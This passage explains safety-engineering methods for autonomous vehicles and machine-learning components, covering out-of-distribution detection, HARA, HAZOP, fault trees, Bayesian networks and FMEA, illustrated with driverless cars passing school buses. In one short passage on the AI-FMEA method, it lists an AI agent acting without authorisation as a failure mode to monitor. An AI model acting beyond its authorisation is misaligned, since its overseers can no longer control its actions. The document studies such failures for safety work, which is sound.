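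The third premise has held up least well. When Dreyfus wrote, a program contained only the knowledge that programmers typed into it. Several recent driving systems use *vision-language models*, large networks trained on images and text about much more than driving. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes one that Waymo developed from Google's Gemini models to help with rare and complicated scenes. Its example is a burning vehicle, which a car should not drive past even if the way is physically clear. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 (2025) outputs written reasoning about a scene along with its planned path. NVIDIA found its planning up to 12% more accurate on difficult cases than that of a version that only predicted paths.

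A system like this still has a narrow task, but it has learned about much more than that task. It may have learned from text alone that drivers should obey an officer over a traffic light. The third premise is still strictly true, because the system responds only to what it learned, but the premise rules out far less than it did in 1972.

General knowledge helps only if it affects what the car does. A vision-language model that correctly described a lane as closed would have made no difference in May if the planner had ranked an obstacle in the next lane as the greater danger. Waymo has not disclosed whether the cars that entered the closures were running such a model, so the incidents are weak evidence for or against these models.

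Another objection is that the argument also applies to human drivers, who respond only to what they have learned and can misread context too. In Austin, five human drivers passed the same school bus that the Waymo car did. On this view, the argument gives no reason to expect a narrow system to do worse than a person. Waymo says that its cars do better than comparable human drivers overall.

This objection is right about the conclusion, which is that misreadings will happen, not that they will happen at any particular rate. A company could accept every premise and still build a car that misreads context less often than people do. But the cars in a fleet share their software and therefore its gaps, which is probably why seven of them drove through a lane closure on one day in May and three did so on one day in November. Human drivers sometimes copy each other's mistakes, but they were not all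 taught to drive in the same way.

### How detectors of unfamiliar inputs work

Designers may not be able to prevent every misreading, but a system might be able to detect inputs it is likely to misread and request help. *Out-of-distribution detection* is meant to do this. It scores each input by how much it differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Most methods base the score on confidence, distance or density.

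The simplest method uses the classifier's confidence. An image classifier produces a raw score for each of its categories and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the scores for car, truck and bus are 4, 1 and 0, the standard conversion (raise *e* to each score, then divide by the total) gives car a probability of about 0.94. If they are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, car gets only about 0.40. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed treating a low top probability as a warning in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2017). This method can miss unfamiliar objects because the probabilities must add up to 1 even if the object is a piano. If the piano looks a little more like a truck than a car or a bus, the classifier can still give truck a very high probability.

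Distance methods use a network's features, the long list of numbers that represents an image just before the network produces its output. One can treat this list as a point in a space with many dimensions. Training images of trucks form one cluster of points and those of buses another. Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018) measured how far a new image lies from the nearest cluster, adjusting for the cluster's spread in each direction, so that a given distance counts for more in a direction where the training images hardly vary. Later methods measure the distance to the nearest individual training images instead. With either approach, two scenes that differ only in something the features don't capture will land on nearly the same point, so the detector will miss the difference too.

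Density methods train a separate model to estimate how probable an image is and raise an alarm when the probability is low. These methods can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained such models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models assigned higher probability to the house numbers than to the kind of photograph they were trained on.

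Researchers usually report a detector's quality as the chance that it scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing would give 50%. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, tests detectors attached to a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The simple confidence method scored about 85% on unfamiliar pictures that were very different from the familiar ones and about 76% on similar ones. One of the strongest methods in the comparison, which trims the network's internal activity before computing a score, reached about 96% on the very different pictures but only 78% on the similar ones. Lee and colleagues' distance method scored 74% on the very different pictures and 55% on the similar ones.

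Detectors built on vision-language models do better on some tests. Xue Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared each image with the names of the categories a system is meant to recognise and with a large set of unrelated words. On their main test, the method detected about 75% of unfamiliar images when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 5% of familiar ones.

### Unfamiliarity and error

These tests score a detector on whether it recognises that a picture came from a different collection, but an operator wants to know whether the system is about to make a mistake. Joris Guérin and colleagues made this criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023), arguing that developers should judge a monitor by whether it catches the network's errors. A network may handle a strange image correctly, in which case the alarm is a nuisance, and it may get a familiar one wrong without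 any alarm. Yucen Lily Li and colleagues went further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), arguing that uncertainty and distance in feature space are different properties from being out of distribution, and that larger models or more data won't remove the mismatch.

Paul Jaeger and colleagues (2023) compared a range of methods for catching classification errors from all sources. The plain confidence score, the oldest method, performed best overall, despite several years of work on more elaborate ones.

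The criticism is especially serious for out-of-context inputs. An image of cones beside an empty lane may be so similar to the training images that a detector would not flag it. A monitor could look for signs of a closure, such as an empty lane beside a full one, but its designers would then again have to list the facts that matter.

Even a good detector would struggle with the arithmetic. Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is out of context, and that a detector catches 95% of such inputs while raising false alarms on 5% of the rest. In a million inputs:

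- 100 are out of context, and the detector catches 95 of them.
- 999,900 are not, and the detector raises a false alarm on 49,995 of them.
- There are 50,090 alarms in all, so about 1 alarm in 530 is right.

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a car that met a new scene every ten seconds would raise a false alarm roughly every three minutes, but would meet a real out-of-context scene only about once in 28 hours of driving. A person receiving these alarms would soon stop taking them seriously. For even half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

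The calculation assumes that every input is a separate event and every alarm is equally disruptive, which overstates the problem of false alarms. A car receives many successive frames of the same scene, so it can wait for an alarm to persist before responding, although this helps little if the detector makes the same mistake in every frame. It can also respond by slowing a little, so that a false alarm delays it by only a few seconds.

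The base rate of out-of-context scenes matters most, and an operator can sometimes raise it by running the detector only where such scenes are more common. Near known roadworks, perhaps 1 scene in 100 is out of context. The same detector would then be right in about 1 alarm in 6, which is enough to justify asking a remote assistant. This approach would not help a car approaching an unmapped closure.

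## Hazard identification and fault trees

A detector of unfamiliar inputs helps only once the car is on the road. Before then, engineers try to work out on paper how the car could go wrong. One of their oldest tools is the fault tree. Each tree starts from a single unwanted event, so engineers first need a list of hazards to choose from.

### Making the list

In aviation, the list of hazards comes from a *functional hazard assessment*, in which experts fill in a table covering every function of the aircraft. For each function, the table gives the phases of operation in which it matters, the ways it can fail, the effects of each failure and any mitigations, according to Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues in *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*. The experts do this for the whole aircraft and then for each of its systems. Engineers base later requirements and tests on the table,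 so a poor assessment can lead them to test an aircraft thoroughly against the wrong requirements.

Autonomy makes the hazard table harder to fill in. If a pilot fails to notice a storm, the traditional assessment treats this as human error, a matter for pilot training. If software flies the aircraft, noticing the storm is one more function that can fail. Severity also depends more on the surroundings. Mbaye and colleagues point out that losing an unmanned aircraft over a city is different from losing it over countryside.

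Car makers use *hazard analysis and risk assessment* (HARA), which ISO 26262 requires. The analyst pairs a wrong behaviour with a driving situation and rates the pair on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often the car is in that situation.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that fewer than 90% of drivers or other road users could avoid the harm.

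The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how strict the development process must be. If none of the ratings is zero, adding them reproduces the standard's table: 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. A hazard with a lower total needs only ordinary quality management.

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, work through an example from the framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams. The vehicle ahead swerves around another that has stopped partly in the lane, and the automated car carries straight on. They rate this hazard S3 for severity, E2 for exposure and C3 for controllability, which gives ASIL B. They also use illustrative numbers to calculate how reliable the car must be. If the situation arises once in 50 hours and 1 in 10 of the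 resulting crashes is fatal, a car that never reacted would have 2 fatal crashes per 1,000 hours. To keep the rate below 1 per billion hours, the car must fail to react in fewer than 5 of every 10 million such encounters.

For a driverless car that passes a school bus with active signals, an analyst might choose a severity rating of S3, because the car could kill a child, and a controllability rating of C3, because there is no driver to brake. The analyst has more discretion over exposure. A city robotaxi probably meets a stopped school bus at least once a month, which suggests E3 and therefore ASIL C. If the analyst narrows the situation to a bus with a child already in the car's path, E2 might be defensible, which would lower the rating to ASIL B even though the car and the street are the same. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst can lower exposure by adding detail to the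 scenario.

Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) excludes the causes of wrong behaviour by design, so a scenario should mention rain only if rain changes the consequences. This keeps the list of scenarios manageable, but the analyst still has to think of the ways the system could behave wrongly, and Werling and colleagues know of no method that is sure to find them all.

Chemical engineers developed the *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) for process plants. A team applies a standard set of guide words to each function in turn, as prompts for identifying hazards. The table shows some of them applied to the function "stop for a school bus and wait until its signals are off".

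| Guide word | What the car might do |
|---|---|
| No | Drive past without stopping |
| Early | Set off while the stop arm is still out |
| Late | Stay where it is long after the bus has left |
| Part of | Respond to the stop arm but not to red lights alone |
| As well as | Also stop for parked school buses with no signals on |
| Other than | Drive around the bus instead of waiting |

The HAZOP guide word "early" covers what Waymo's cars did in both the autumn and January events. The team would then look for causes and existing safeguards. VDA warns, however, that HAZOP is weak at finding risks that come from interactions between components. A team that studied the priority-vehicle rule by itself could easily have approved it. HAZOP also doesn't assess how serious a risk is, so the team still needs something like HARA.

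### Building the tree

H. A. Watson developed the fault tree at Bell Laboratories in 1962, while evaluating the launch control system of the Minuteman missile for the US Air Force. The method suits events like an unintended launch, where there is no record of past cases to count but engineers know the system's parts and how they connect. Boeing soon applied fault trees to the whole of the next Minuteman system, and to civil aircraft from about 1966.

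The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose one unwanted event, the *top event*.
2. Ask what could directly cause it. If any one of the causes is enough, join them with an OR gate. If they must all occur, use an AND gate.
3. Do the same for each cause, and stop at *basic events*, which the analyst has no need or no means to break down further.
4. Find the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the top event.
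5. If the basic events have known probabilities, calculate the probability of the top event.

Here is a small fault tree for the school bus. The rates are invented and apply to each encounter with a bus that has its signals on.

```
Car passes a bus with active signals
└── OR
    ├── A. Software does not perceive the signals      1 in 10,000
    ├── B. Software perceives them, but the
    │      planner resumes driving                     2 in 10,000
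    └── AND                                            1 in 10,000
        ├── C. Car asks for help                       1 in 100
        └── D. Assistant would answer wrongly          1 in 100
```

Event C, the car asking for help, is part of the design rather than a fault. It belongs in the tree because a wrong answer can do damage only if the car has asked. The tree also assumes that the car acts on whatever the assistant replies. If the software sometimes rejected wrong answers, the AND gate would need a third input for the car accepting the answer.

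A *cut set* is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is *minimal* if removing any event would stop it from being a cut set. This tree has three minimal cut sets: A alone, B alone, and C with D. A and C together also form a cut set, but not a minimal one, because A alone is enough. Waymo's autumn failure corresponds to B, and the January failure seems to correspond to C with D.

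If the inputs to an AND gate are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the branch with the assistant has a probability of 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. For an OR gate, the analyst calculates the chance that none of the inputs occurs and subtracts it from 1:

1 − (0.9999 × 0.9998 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0004

The car therefore passes the bus in about 4 of 10,000 encounters. Adding the probabilities of the three branches gives almost the same answer, because two of them rarely occur at once. B accounts for half of the total, so an engineer with this tree would repair the planner first.

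### When two events share a cause

Multiplying the probabilities at the AND gate is valid only if C and D are independent, and there is good reason to doubt that they are. A car is likely to send a help request when its cameras have a poor view of the bus, perhaps because of low sun or a dirty lens. An assistant looking at images from the same cameras would also have a poor view.

Suppose the view is poor in 5% of encounters, and a poor view raises the probabilities of C and D to 15% each. If their overall rates are to stay at 1 in 100, both must be much rarer when the view is clear.

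| View of the bus | Share of encounters | Car asks for help | Assistant would be wrong | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 5% | 15% | 15% | 2.25% |
| Clear | 95% | 0.26% | 0.26% | 0.0007% |
| All encounters | 100% | 1% | 1% | 0.11% |

The joint probability is now about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the figure for independent events, although neither event has become more common overall. The probability of the top event rises from about 4 to about 14 in 10,000. The branch with the assistant now accounts for nearly four-fifths of that probability, so repairing the planner would remove only about one-seventh of the risk instead of half.

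The assistant's error rate explains the difference. The assistant would be wrong in 1% of all encounters, but it is wrong in about 11% of the encounters where the car queries it. A company that tested its assistants on randomly chosen pictures of school buses would measure the 1%. It could avoid the mistake by checking the answers to real queries, since multiplying the rate of queries by the error rate *on those queries* is correct whether or not the events are independent.

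Shared causes are a danger mainly at AND gates, where backups appear in the tree. OR gates are much less sensitive to them. The probability that at least one of several events occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities, so adding the branch probabilities at an OR gate cannot understate the risk.

How much a shared cause matters depends on how much it raises the probability of each event. If a poor view raised the probabilities of C and D only to 5%, the joint probability would be less than twice the independent figure. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes a model in which the driving policy fails at a rate of 0.001 after perception has failed, and at 0.00001 or less otherwise. Joint failures still contributed little because perception failures were so rare in the model. Those rates were assumed, as are those in the bus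 example. The NTSB has not said whether a poor view played any part in the January event.

### Learned components in a fault tree

VDA advises engineers to use software fault trees mainly to trace causes, because they usually cannot get reliable failure statistics for software. Event B, for example, came from a conflict between a rule and a new prediction method. An engineer who knew enough about that conflict to estimate how often it would occur would have fixed it.

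Learned detectors are more promising because engineers can measure their errors on labelled examples. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) includes a neural network in a fault tree for an aircraft. The network detects No Entry signs during taxiing so that a warning system can alert the crew. Pai treats a missing alert as a minor failure, since the pilots should also be watching for signs. US guidance allows a minor failure about once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this allowance among the parts of the system and concludes that the sign detector may fail in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

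A trained network can have a failure probability even though it always gives the same output for the same image, because, as Pai points out, the images vary. The failure probability is the share of images that the network gets wrong, with each image weighted by how often it occurs. It therefore depends on both the network and its surroundings, so the same network could fail much more often at an airport with faded signs.

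The detector receives 12 images of a sign and confirms it if the network finds it in at least 6. Suppose the network misses the sign in 1 image in 10, the most that Pai's requirement allows. If the misses were independent, the network would miss 7 or more of the 12 images, and the detector would therefore miss the sign, only about 5 times in 100,000, well within the limit. But the misses are unlikely to be independent, because the 12 images show the same sign in much the same light. In the extreme case, where the network misses a given sign in every image or in none, the detector fails on 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the limit.

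Pai concedes that successive images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence only helps to set the requirements, and that engineers must test the finished component on realistic sequences. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the limit on misses per image provides little protection. The test on whole sequences matters far more, and it is demanding. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, engineers would need to test it on about 15,000 signs without a single miss.

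Assuming that sensors fail independently is tempting because it saves so much testing. In another illustrative example from Werling and colleagues, a car has a camera, a radar and a lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and it brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three detect one. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. If the misses are independent, the two-out-of-three vote fails in only about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters.

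But those 1,000 encounters are too few to show that the misses are independent. Even if no two sensors missed the same pedestrian in any of them, the true rate of joint misses could be as high as 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Werling and colleagues present the calculation as a first analysis, and later explain that radar and lidar can both struggle to distinguish a stationary object from its background.

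Other studies have found more causes of failure that sensors share. Strong light can overexpose a camera and saturate a lidar at the same time, and *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that this significantly increased safety violations. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that software can also freeze or delay data before the system combines it, and that a calibration fault can shift an object's apparent position while each sensor still seems to work normally.

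Measuring joint failures is better than assuming a rate for them. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes running a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes, then sorting the results by whether both, one or neither found the object. The share of objects that neither found is the joint miss rate, at least for the kinds of scene in the data.

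### Repairing the method

*Common-cause analysis* identifies anything that could cause several supposedly separate functions to fail at once. In the procedure that VDA describes, a team maps how the functions depend on each other and then asks, for example, what would happen if a shared sensor supplied faulty data. The team also examines shared software libraries and development tools. If it finds a problem, it can recommend more diverse parts or methods. In their voting example, Werling and colleagues train the networks for the three sensors on separate datasets so that the networks are less likely to learn the same mistakes.

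VDA cautions that the search is partly subjective and can miss causes that appear only while the software is running. For the school bus, a team that looked for shared hardware would find the cameras, but might consider only camera breakdowns and overlook low sun, which affects even cameras that are working properly.

Once a team has identified a shared cause, it can represent it in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. In the school-bus example, "view of the bus" would have arrows to "car asks for help" and "assistant would be wrong", and the tables would contain the 15% and 0.26% figures. An analyst can also use the network to reason from effects to causes. Given only that the car passed the bus, the probability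 that it had a poor view rises from 5% to about 80%.

Werling and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to fault trees for detailed work, mainly because a fault tree's events either happen or don't. A car that detects an obstacle late may still brake enough to make the crash less severe. A fault tree with a fixed threshold would count this as a complete miss, whereas a Bayesian network can include the detection distance itself.

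Dai (2025), in *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, drew a fault tree with "object detection failure" at the top and converted it into a Bayesian network. The probabilities came from running a detector on KITTI, a public collection of driving data, and from earlier studies and expert judgement. Dai also added arrows from weather and occlusion (something blocking the view) to missed objects. Given that detection had failed, the probability of occlusion rose from 49.5% to 58.7%, and that of adverse weather from 37.8% to 45.8%.

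Dai concludes that weather and occlusion are the most significant contributors. Their probabilities rose by the most percentage points, but both were already common. The probability of a limitation in the software that combines sensor data rose proportionally more, from 18.0% to 23.9%.

The original tree treats occlusion alone as enough to cause a failure, which would mean that detection fails in at least half of all cases. The results are therefore more useful for comparing causes within the model than for estimating how often a real car would miss something. The added arrows also leave out an important dependency between camera and lidar errors. These errors meet at the tree's only AND gate, where a shared cause such as strong light would have the greatest effect, but the arrows from weather and occlusion lead to missed objects instead.

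Neither an ordinary fault tree nor a basic Bayesian network represents the order of events. *Dynamic fault trees* add gates that do, such as a priority AND gate, which produces its output only if its inputs occur in a particular sequence. Suppose a car asks whether a school bus has its lights on, and the assistant correctly answers "No". The bus driver then turns the lights on, and the car sets off because of the earlier answer. The small tree above has no branch for this failure, because the assistant was right. A priority AND gate could represent it by requiring the answer, the change in the lights and the car setting off to occur in that order. To estimate the probability of this failure, the analyst would need to know how long the car relies on an answer and how often a bus turns on its lights within that time.

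## Failure mode and effects analysis for learned components

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) works forwards from a list of a system's parts or a process's steps. The team asks how each one could fail and what would happen if it did. A fault tree works backwards from a single unwanted event, so it covers only an event the team has already thought of.

The US military introduced the method in 1949. Ford later adapted it for cars, and the Automotive Industry Action Group, a trade body, consolidated the industry's version in 1993, according to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018). The basic procedure has hardly changed since 1949, as Perreault and Gallegos (2026), in *Analysis of Systemic Failures in Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, point out. It goes roughly like this:

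1. Choose a system or subsystem and establish what it is supposed to do.
2. List its failure modes.
3. Work out how each failure mode would affect the user, or whatever else depends on the system.
4. Look for possible causes, and note any controls that already prevent or catch them.
5. Score each failure and sort the list by score.
6. Improve the design where the scores are too high, then score it again.

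### The risk priority number

Traditionally, the team gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, occurrence (how likely it is) and detection. A high detection score means people would probably not notice the failure in time. Multiplying the three scores gives the *risk priority number* (RPN).

A failure that would kill somebody but is rare and easy to catch might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 (severity × occurrence × detection), while a moderate nuisance might score 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A team that prioritises by score will work on the nuisance first.

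Ranking the deadly failure lower could be right if it is rare enough, but multiplying the scores can't show that the order is right, because the scores are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. If the team relabelled the top of the severity scale as 30 instead of 10, the order of severities would stay the same, yet the deadly failure would score 120 and come first.

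*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) lists several more problems with the arithmetic. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as an RPN. Some, such as 60 and 72, can each come from 24 different combinations of scores, which may describe very different risks. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the RPN if the other scores are both 8, but only 24 if they are 3 and 8.

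The scores can also be wrong. Perreault and Gallegos examined worksheets from a large maker of medical devices. One row described a processor that might be too slow for a new image-stabilising feature, which would crash the system. The team gave this a severity of 8 and an occurrence of 5, but a detection score of 1, because it expected testing to expose the problem. This gave an RPN of 40, and the company accepted the risk. The testing proved ineffective, and the company had to correct the problem in a later release. With a detection score of 6, the RPN would have been 240.

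Another row concerned an algorithm with AI elements that draws boundaries around objects in video. Severity was scored 10 because a wrong boundary could mislead the user, but occurrence and detection were scored 3 each, so the RPN was only 90. The team could not have known how often the algorithm would be wrong, since nobody had trained it yet. A row about overheating got an RPN of 200, although Perreault and Gallegos found that it described the system shutting down as intended.

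The car industry has since moved away from the RPN. According to Reliamag's trade guide *How to Perform FMEA*, the handbook that the American and German industry associations published jointly in 2019 replaced the RPN with a lookup table called *Action Priority* because of the RPN's mathematical problems. The team looks up its three scores in the table to find a high, medium or low priority. Severity counts most, so a failure with a severity of 10 and other scores of 2 and 7 gets high priority with an RPN of 140, while one with a severity of 4 and other scores of 7 and 6 gets only medium priority with an RPN of 168.

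The table helps less in the example above. It gives low priority to both the deadly failure and the nuisance because their occurrence and detection scores are low, which is reasonable if those scores are right.

### No parts to list

To analyse a brake, an engineer can list its hoses, seals and valves. A trained network also has components, millions of numbers arranged in layers, but a row of the analysis that began "weight 48,112 is too high" would be useless because nobody could fill in the effect. One reason such systems are hard to assure, according to Zeller's Siemens presentation *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, is that they don't divide easily into functional blocks that people can understand.

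One way to apply failure mode and effects analysis to a neural network is to treat the network as a single part and analyse its outputs. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) supports this by arguing that faults in a network's structure or training data can only raise its error rate. If so, every failure is an incorrect output for some input, as in most ordinary software, and the existing methods still apply.

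An FMEA table needs separate rows for different kinds of incorrect output, because their effects differ. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) gives the example of reading a 60 km/h limit as 120 km/h, which could make a car speed dangerously. The opposite mistake would make it drive much too slowly on a fast road. An ordinary accuracy score counts each of these as one error.

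Here is what the rows might look like for a component that reports school buses with active signals:

| Output failure | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The component does not report the bus | The car drives past |
| False | It reports signals on a parked bus | The car blocks the street |
| Late | It reports the bus when the car is nearly level with it | The car brakes hard or stops beside the children |
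| Misplaced | It puts the bus on a side street | The car decides that it need not stop |
| Inconsistent | Its report switches between "active" and "not active" | The car stops, then sets off too early |

The list of failure modes also has to include failures that nobody has thought of. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) suggests adding a generic "unknown failure mode" to each output. This makes the list formally complete and may be useful for software that monitors the system while it runs. But it is of little use to an analyst, since nobody can say what an unknown failure would do or how to prevent it.

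Analysing outputs helps a team identify which errors matter, but reveals little about their causes. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* contains a worked FMEA that gives only three causes for a faulty prediction. Hardware failure has a risk priority number (RPN) of 5, improper input has 30, and a "non-robust model" has 240, largely because its detection score is 10, the worst possible. But an engineer who knows only that the model isn't robust still has to find out what to change.

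### The process that made the model

The other response is to analyse how people built the network, because that process has steps to list. Manufacturers already use process FMEA to identify what could go wrong at each stage of making something. In April 2025 Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues applied it to machine learning in *Introducing The ML FMEA*. Most of them worked at Torc Robotics, which develops autonomous trucks. Their open-source template divides the work into eleven steps, each with several possible failures and controls. The table gives one or two for each step.

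| Step | What can go wrong | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The request omits data that the model will need | Define the problem clearly |
| 2. Collect data | The data contain too few rare events | Sample a wide range of situations |
| 3. Ingest data | Sensor timings don't match, or messages get lost | Synchronise sensors and resend lost data |
| 4. Validate data | Corrupt or duplicate records go unnoticed | Check formats and outliers automatically |
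| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias | Use a standard cleaning procedure |
| 6. Train model | The model fits the training data too closely | Train and test on different portions in turn |
| 7. Tune model | Poorly chosen settings reduce performance | Search the settings systematically |
| 8. Analyse model | A single measure hides weaknesses | Use several measures and study the errors |
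| 9. Deploy model | Combining the model with other software creates new failures | Set performance thresholds for release |
| 10. Validate model | The test data are unrepresentative, or derive from the training data | Use independent data and real-world tests |
| 11. Analyse model feedback | Performance declines unnoticed | Monitor changes in data and results |

The template already lists the failure modes, causes and usual controls. A team adds the effects on its own system, the three scores, the actions it will take and who is responsible for them. Guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" help the team find more failures, as they do in a hazard and operability study.

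Some of the suggested controls are poorly matched to their failures. For a poor choice of algorithm, the template recommends a systematic search of the settings, which would tune the algorithm but not replace it. For inadequate data preparation, it recommends documenting every transformation, which would help trace the mistake later but wouldn't prevent it. The order of the steps is also odd for a safety method, because validation comes after deployment. A team that followed it literally could put a model into service before checking it on independent data.

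The 2025 paper does not include a full worked application, which Schmitt and colleagues say is still needed. The follow-up paper, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), describes applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots and adds two stages. "Step Zero" covers defining the problem and analysing the hazards of the whole system. A new "Step 5" covers constructing the *ground truth*, the answers that developers treat as correct during training, or the reward signal if the system learns by trial and error.

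Both additions fill important gaps. The original list had no separate labelling step between data preparation and training, even though a model will reproduce a consistent labelling mistake. It also began with data requests, by which time a team may already have chosen the wrong problem. Uber's failure to provide for people crossing mid-block in Tempe looks like this kind of mistake.

The 2026 version also has scoring criteria written for machine learning, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous. The occurrence score for a cracked seal reflects how often seals crack, but such a score is hard to apply to a labelling rule, which is either right or wrong and, if wrong, may affect a hundred thousand examples.

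### Three rows for the school bus

The rows below apply the extended method to a new model that predicts what other road users intend to do. The causes and scores are invented, and Waymo has not published the cause of its failure in anything like this detail.

| Step | Failure and cause | Effect | Present control | S × O × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Few school buses, because most collection took place in summer | The model treats a bus picking up children like one stuck in traffic | A count of examples by type of scene | 10 × 4 × 3 = 120 |
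| Construct ground truth | Labellers mark stopped buses as waiting to move, without checking their signals | The model predicts that the bus wants the car out of its way | A second labeller checks a sample | 10 × 3 × 5 = 150 |
| Deploy model | The new model passes its own tests, but nobody tests it with the old rule about priority vehicles | The car decides that it is impeding the bus and drives on | An accuracy test of the prediction model alone | 10 × 3 × 8 = 240 |

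The deployment row is the closest to what Waymo reported. Its detection score is high because testing the accuracy of predictions does not test the rule that acts on them. The team could add a test that replays recorded school-bus stops through the complete driving software before each release. If that lowered the detection score from 8 to 2, the RPN would fall to 60 and the row would drop to the bottom of the list. The failure would be just as dangerous as before, so the lower ranking would be justified only if the replay test were that good, and the medical device company was equally confident in its own testing.

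That row is easy to write after the event, but beforehand the team would have had to think of the old priority-vehicle rule. Perreault and Gallegos propose a filter that could help. No team can analyse every part of a complex product, so the filter includes only parts that are new to the organisation, unique (the first of their kind) or difficult. "Difficult" covers established parts reused under changed conditions. The prediction model would qualify as new. The rule would qualify as difficult because it was about to receive estimates from a different source, but a team that analysed only new components would have left it out.

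FMEA normally considers components one at a time, so it is weaker on failures that arise between them. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing, although no single component appears to have failed.

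Their "AI-FMEA" therefore has four levels. The first covers technical components such as the model and its data. The second covers the operating loop, in which an AI agent might choose the wrong tool or rely on an outdated memory. The third covers conduct, such as acting without authorisation, and the fourth covers networks of agents and the organisations that oversee them. Each failure mode is listed with the signals that would reveal it, such as high-confidence errors for an overconfident model. These signals are more useful than a detection score alone, because the team then knows what to measure. But listing levels doesn't identify the particular interaction that matters. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), covered in the next section, addresses that problem by examining the commands a system gives.

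### The medical algorithmic audit

Doctors have used FMEA to look for errors in clinical AI. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, set out a procedure that either the developers of a system or the hospital using it can follow. It has five stages:

1. In scoping, the auditors define what the system is for, what benefits it should bring and which outcomes would be unacceptable.
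2. In mapping, they trace both the system and the clinical task around it, and use FMEA to list and rank the risks.
3. They then collect the data, documents and earlier test results, along with the model itself if they can get it.
4. In testing, they study the model's errors, compare its performance on different groups of patients and images, and try inputs designed to make it fail.
5. In reflection, they decide what to do, which may mean retraining the model, restricting its use or withdrawing it.

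Liu and colleagues treat a failure mode as a pattern of errors that recurs under certain conditions, so finding one means looking at many errors together. They use the risk priority number only to decide which risks to examine first. They warn that it does not measure safety and that auditors should not set a threshold below which a risk counts as acceptable.

In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) compared a network that detects hip fractures in X-rays with five radiologists, using 200 images with fractures and 200 without. The network had a 0.994 probability of rating a randomly chosen fracture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy hip, against 0.969 for the radiologists. On 81 images from a hospital in California, the network still scored 0.980.

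In the FMEA for this network, the auditors scored only severity and occurrence, each from 1 to 4. They left out detection because hospital staff could not easily notice most of the errors, so nearly every row would have had the same detection score.

A radiologist then reviewed every error in the 400 images. Hips with abnormal bones, such as those affected by Paget's disease, were unusually common among the errors. The auditors labelled all such cases and found that the network's error rate on them was 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. The network also missed some fractures that were extremely obvious to a person. If both error rates refer to the 400 images, there were only 10 errors, and the group with abnormal bones cannot have contained more than 20 hips. The 50% is therefore a rough figure, and Liu and colleagues advise auditors to confirm such findings on a larger sample. Even so, a hospital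 would want to know about it before relying on the network for these patients.

The review of actual errors exposed this problem, apparently without any help from the FMEA table. The auditors used the table to help decide which kinds of fracture and patient to label and compare. This seems a sensible way to divide the work for learned components, because an expert can predict some of the cases in which a network will fail but not others, such as images that look easy to a doctor.

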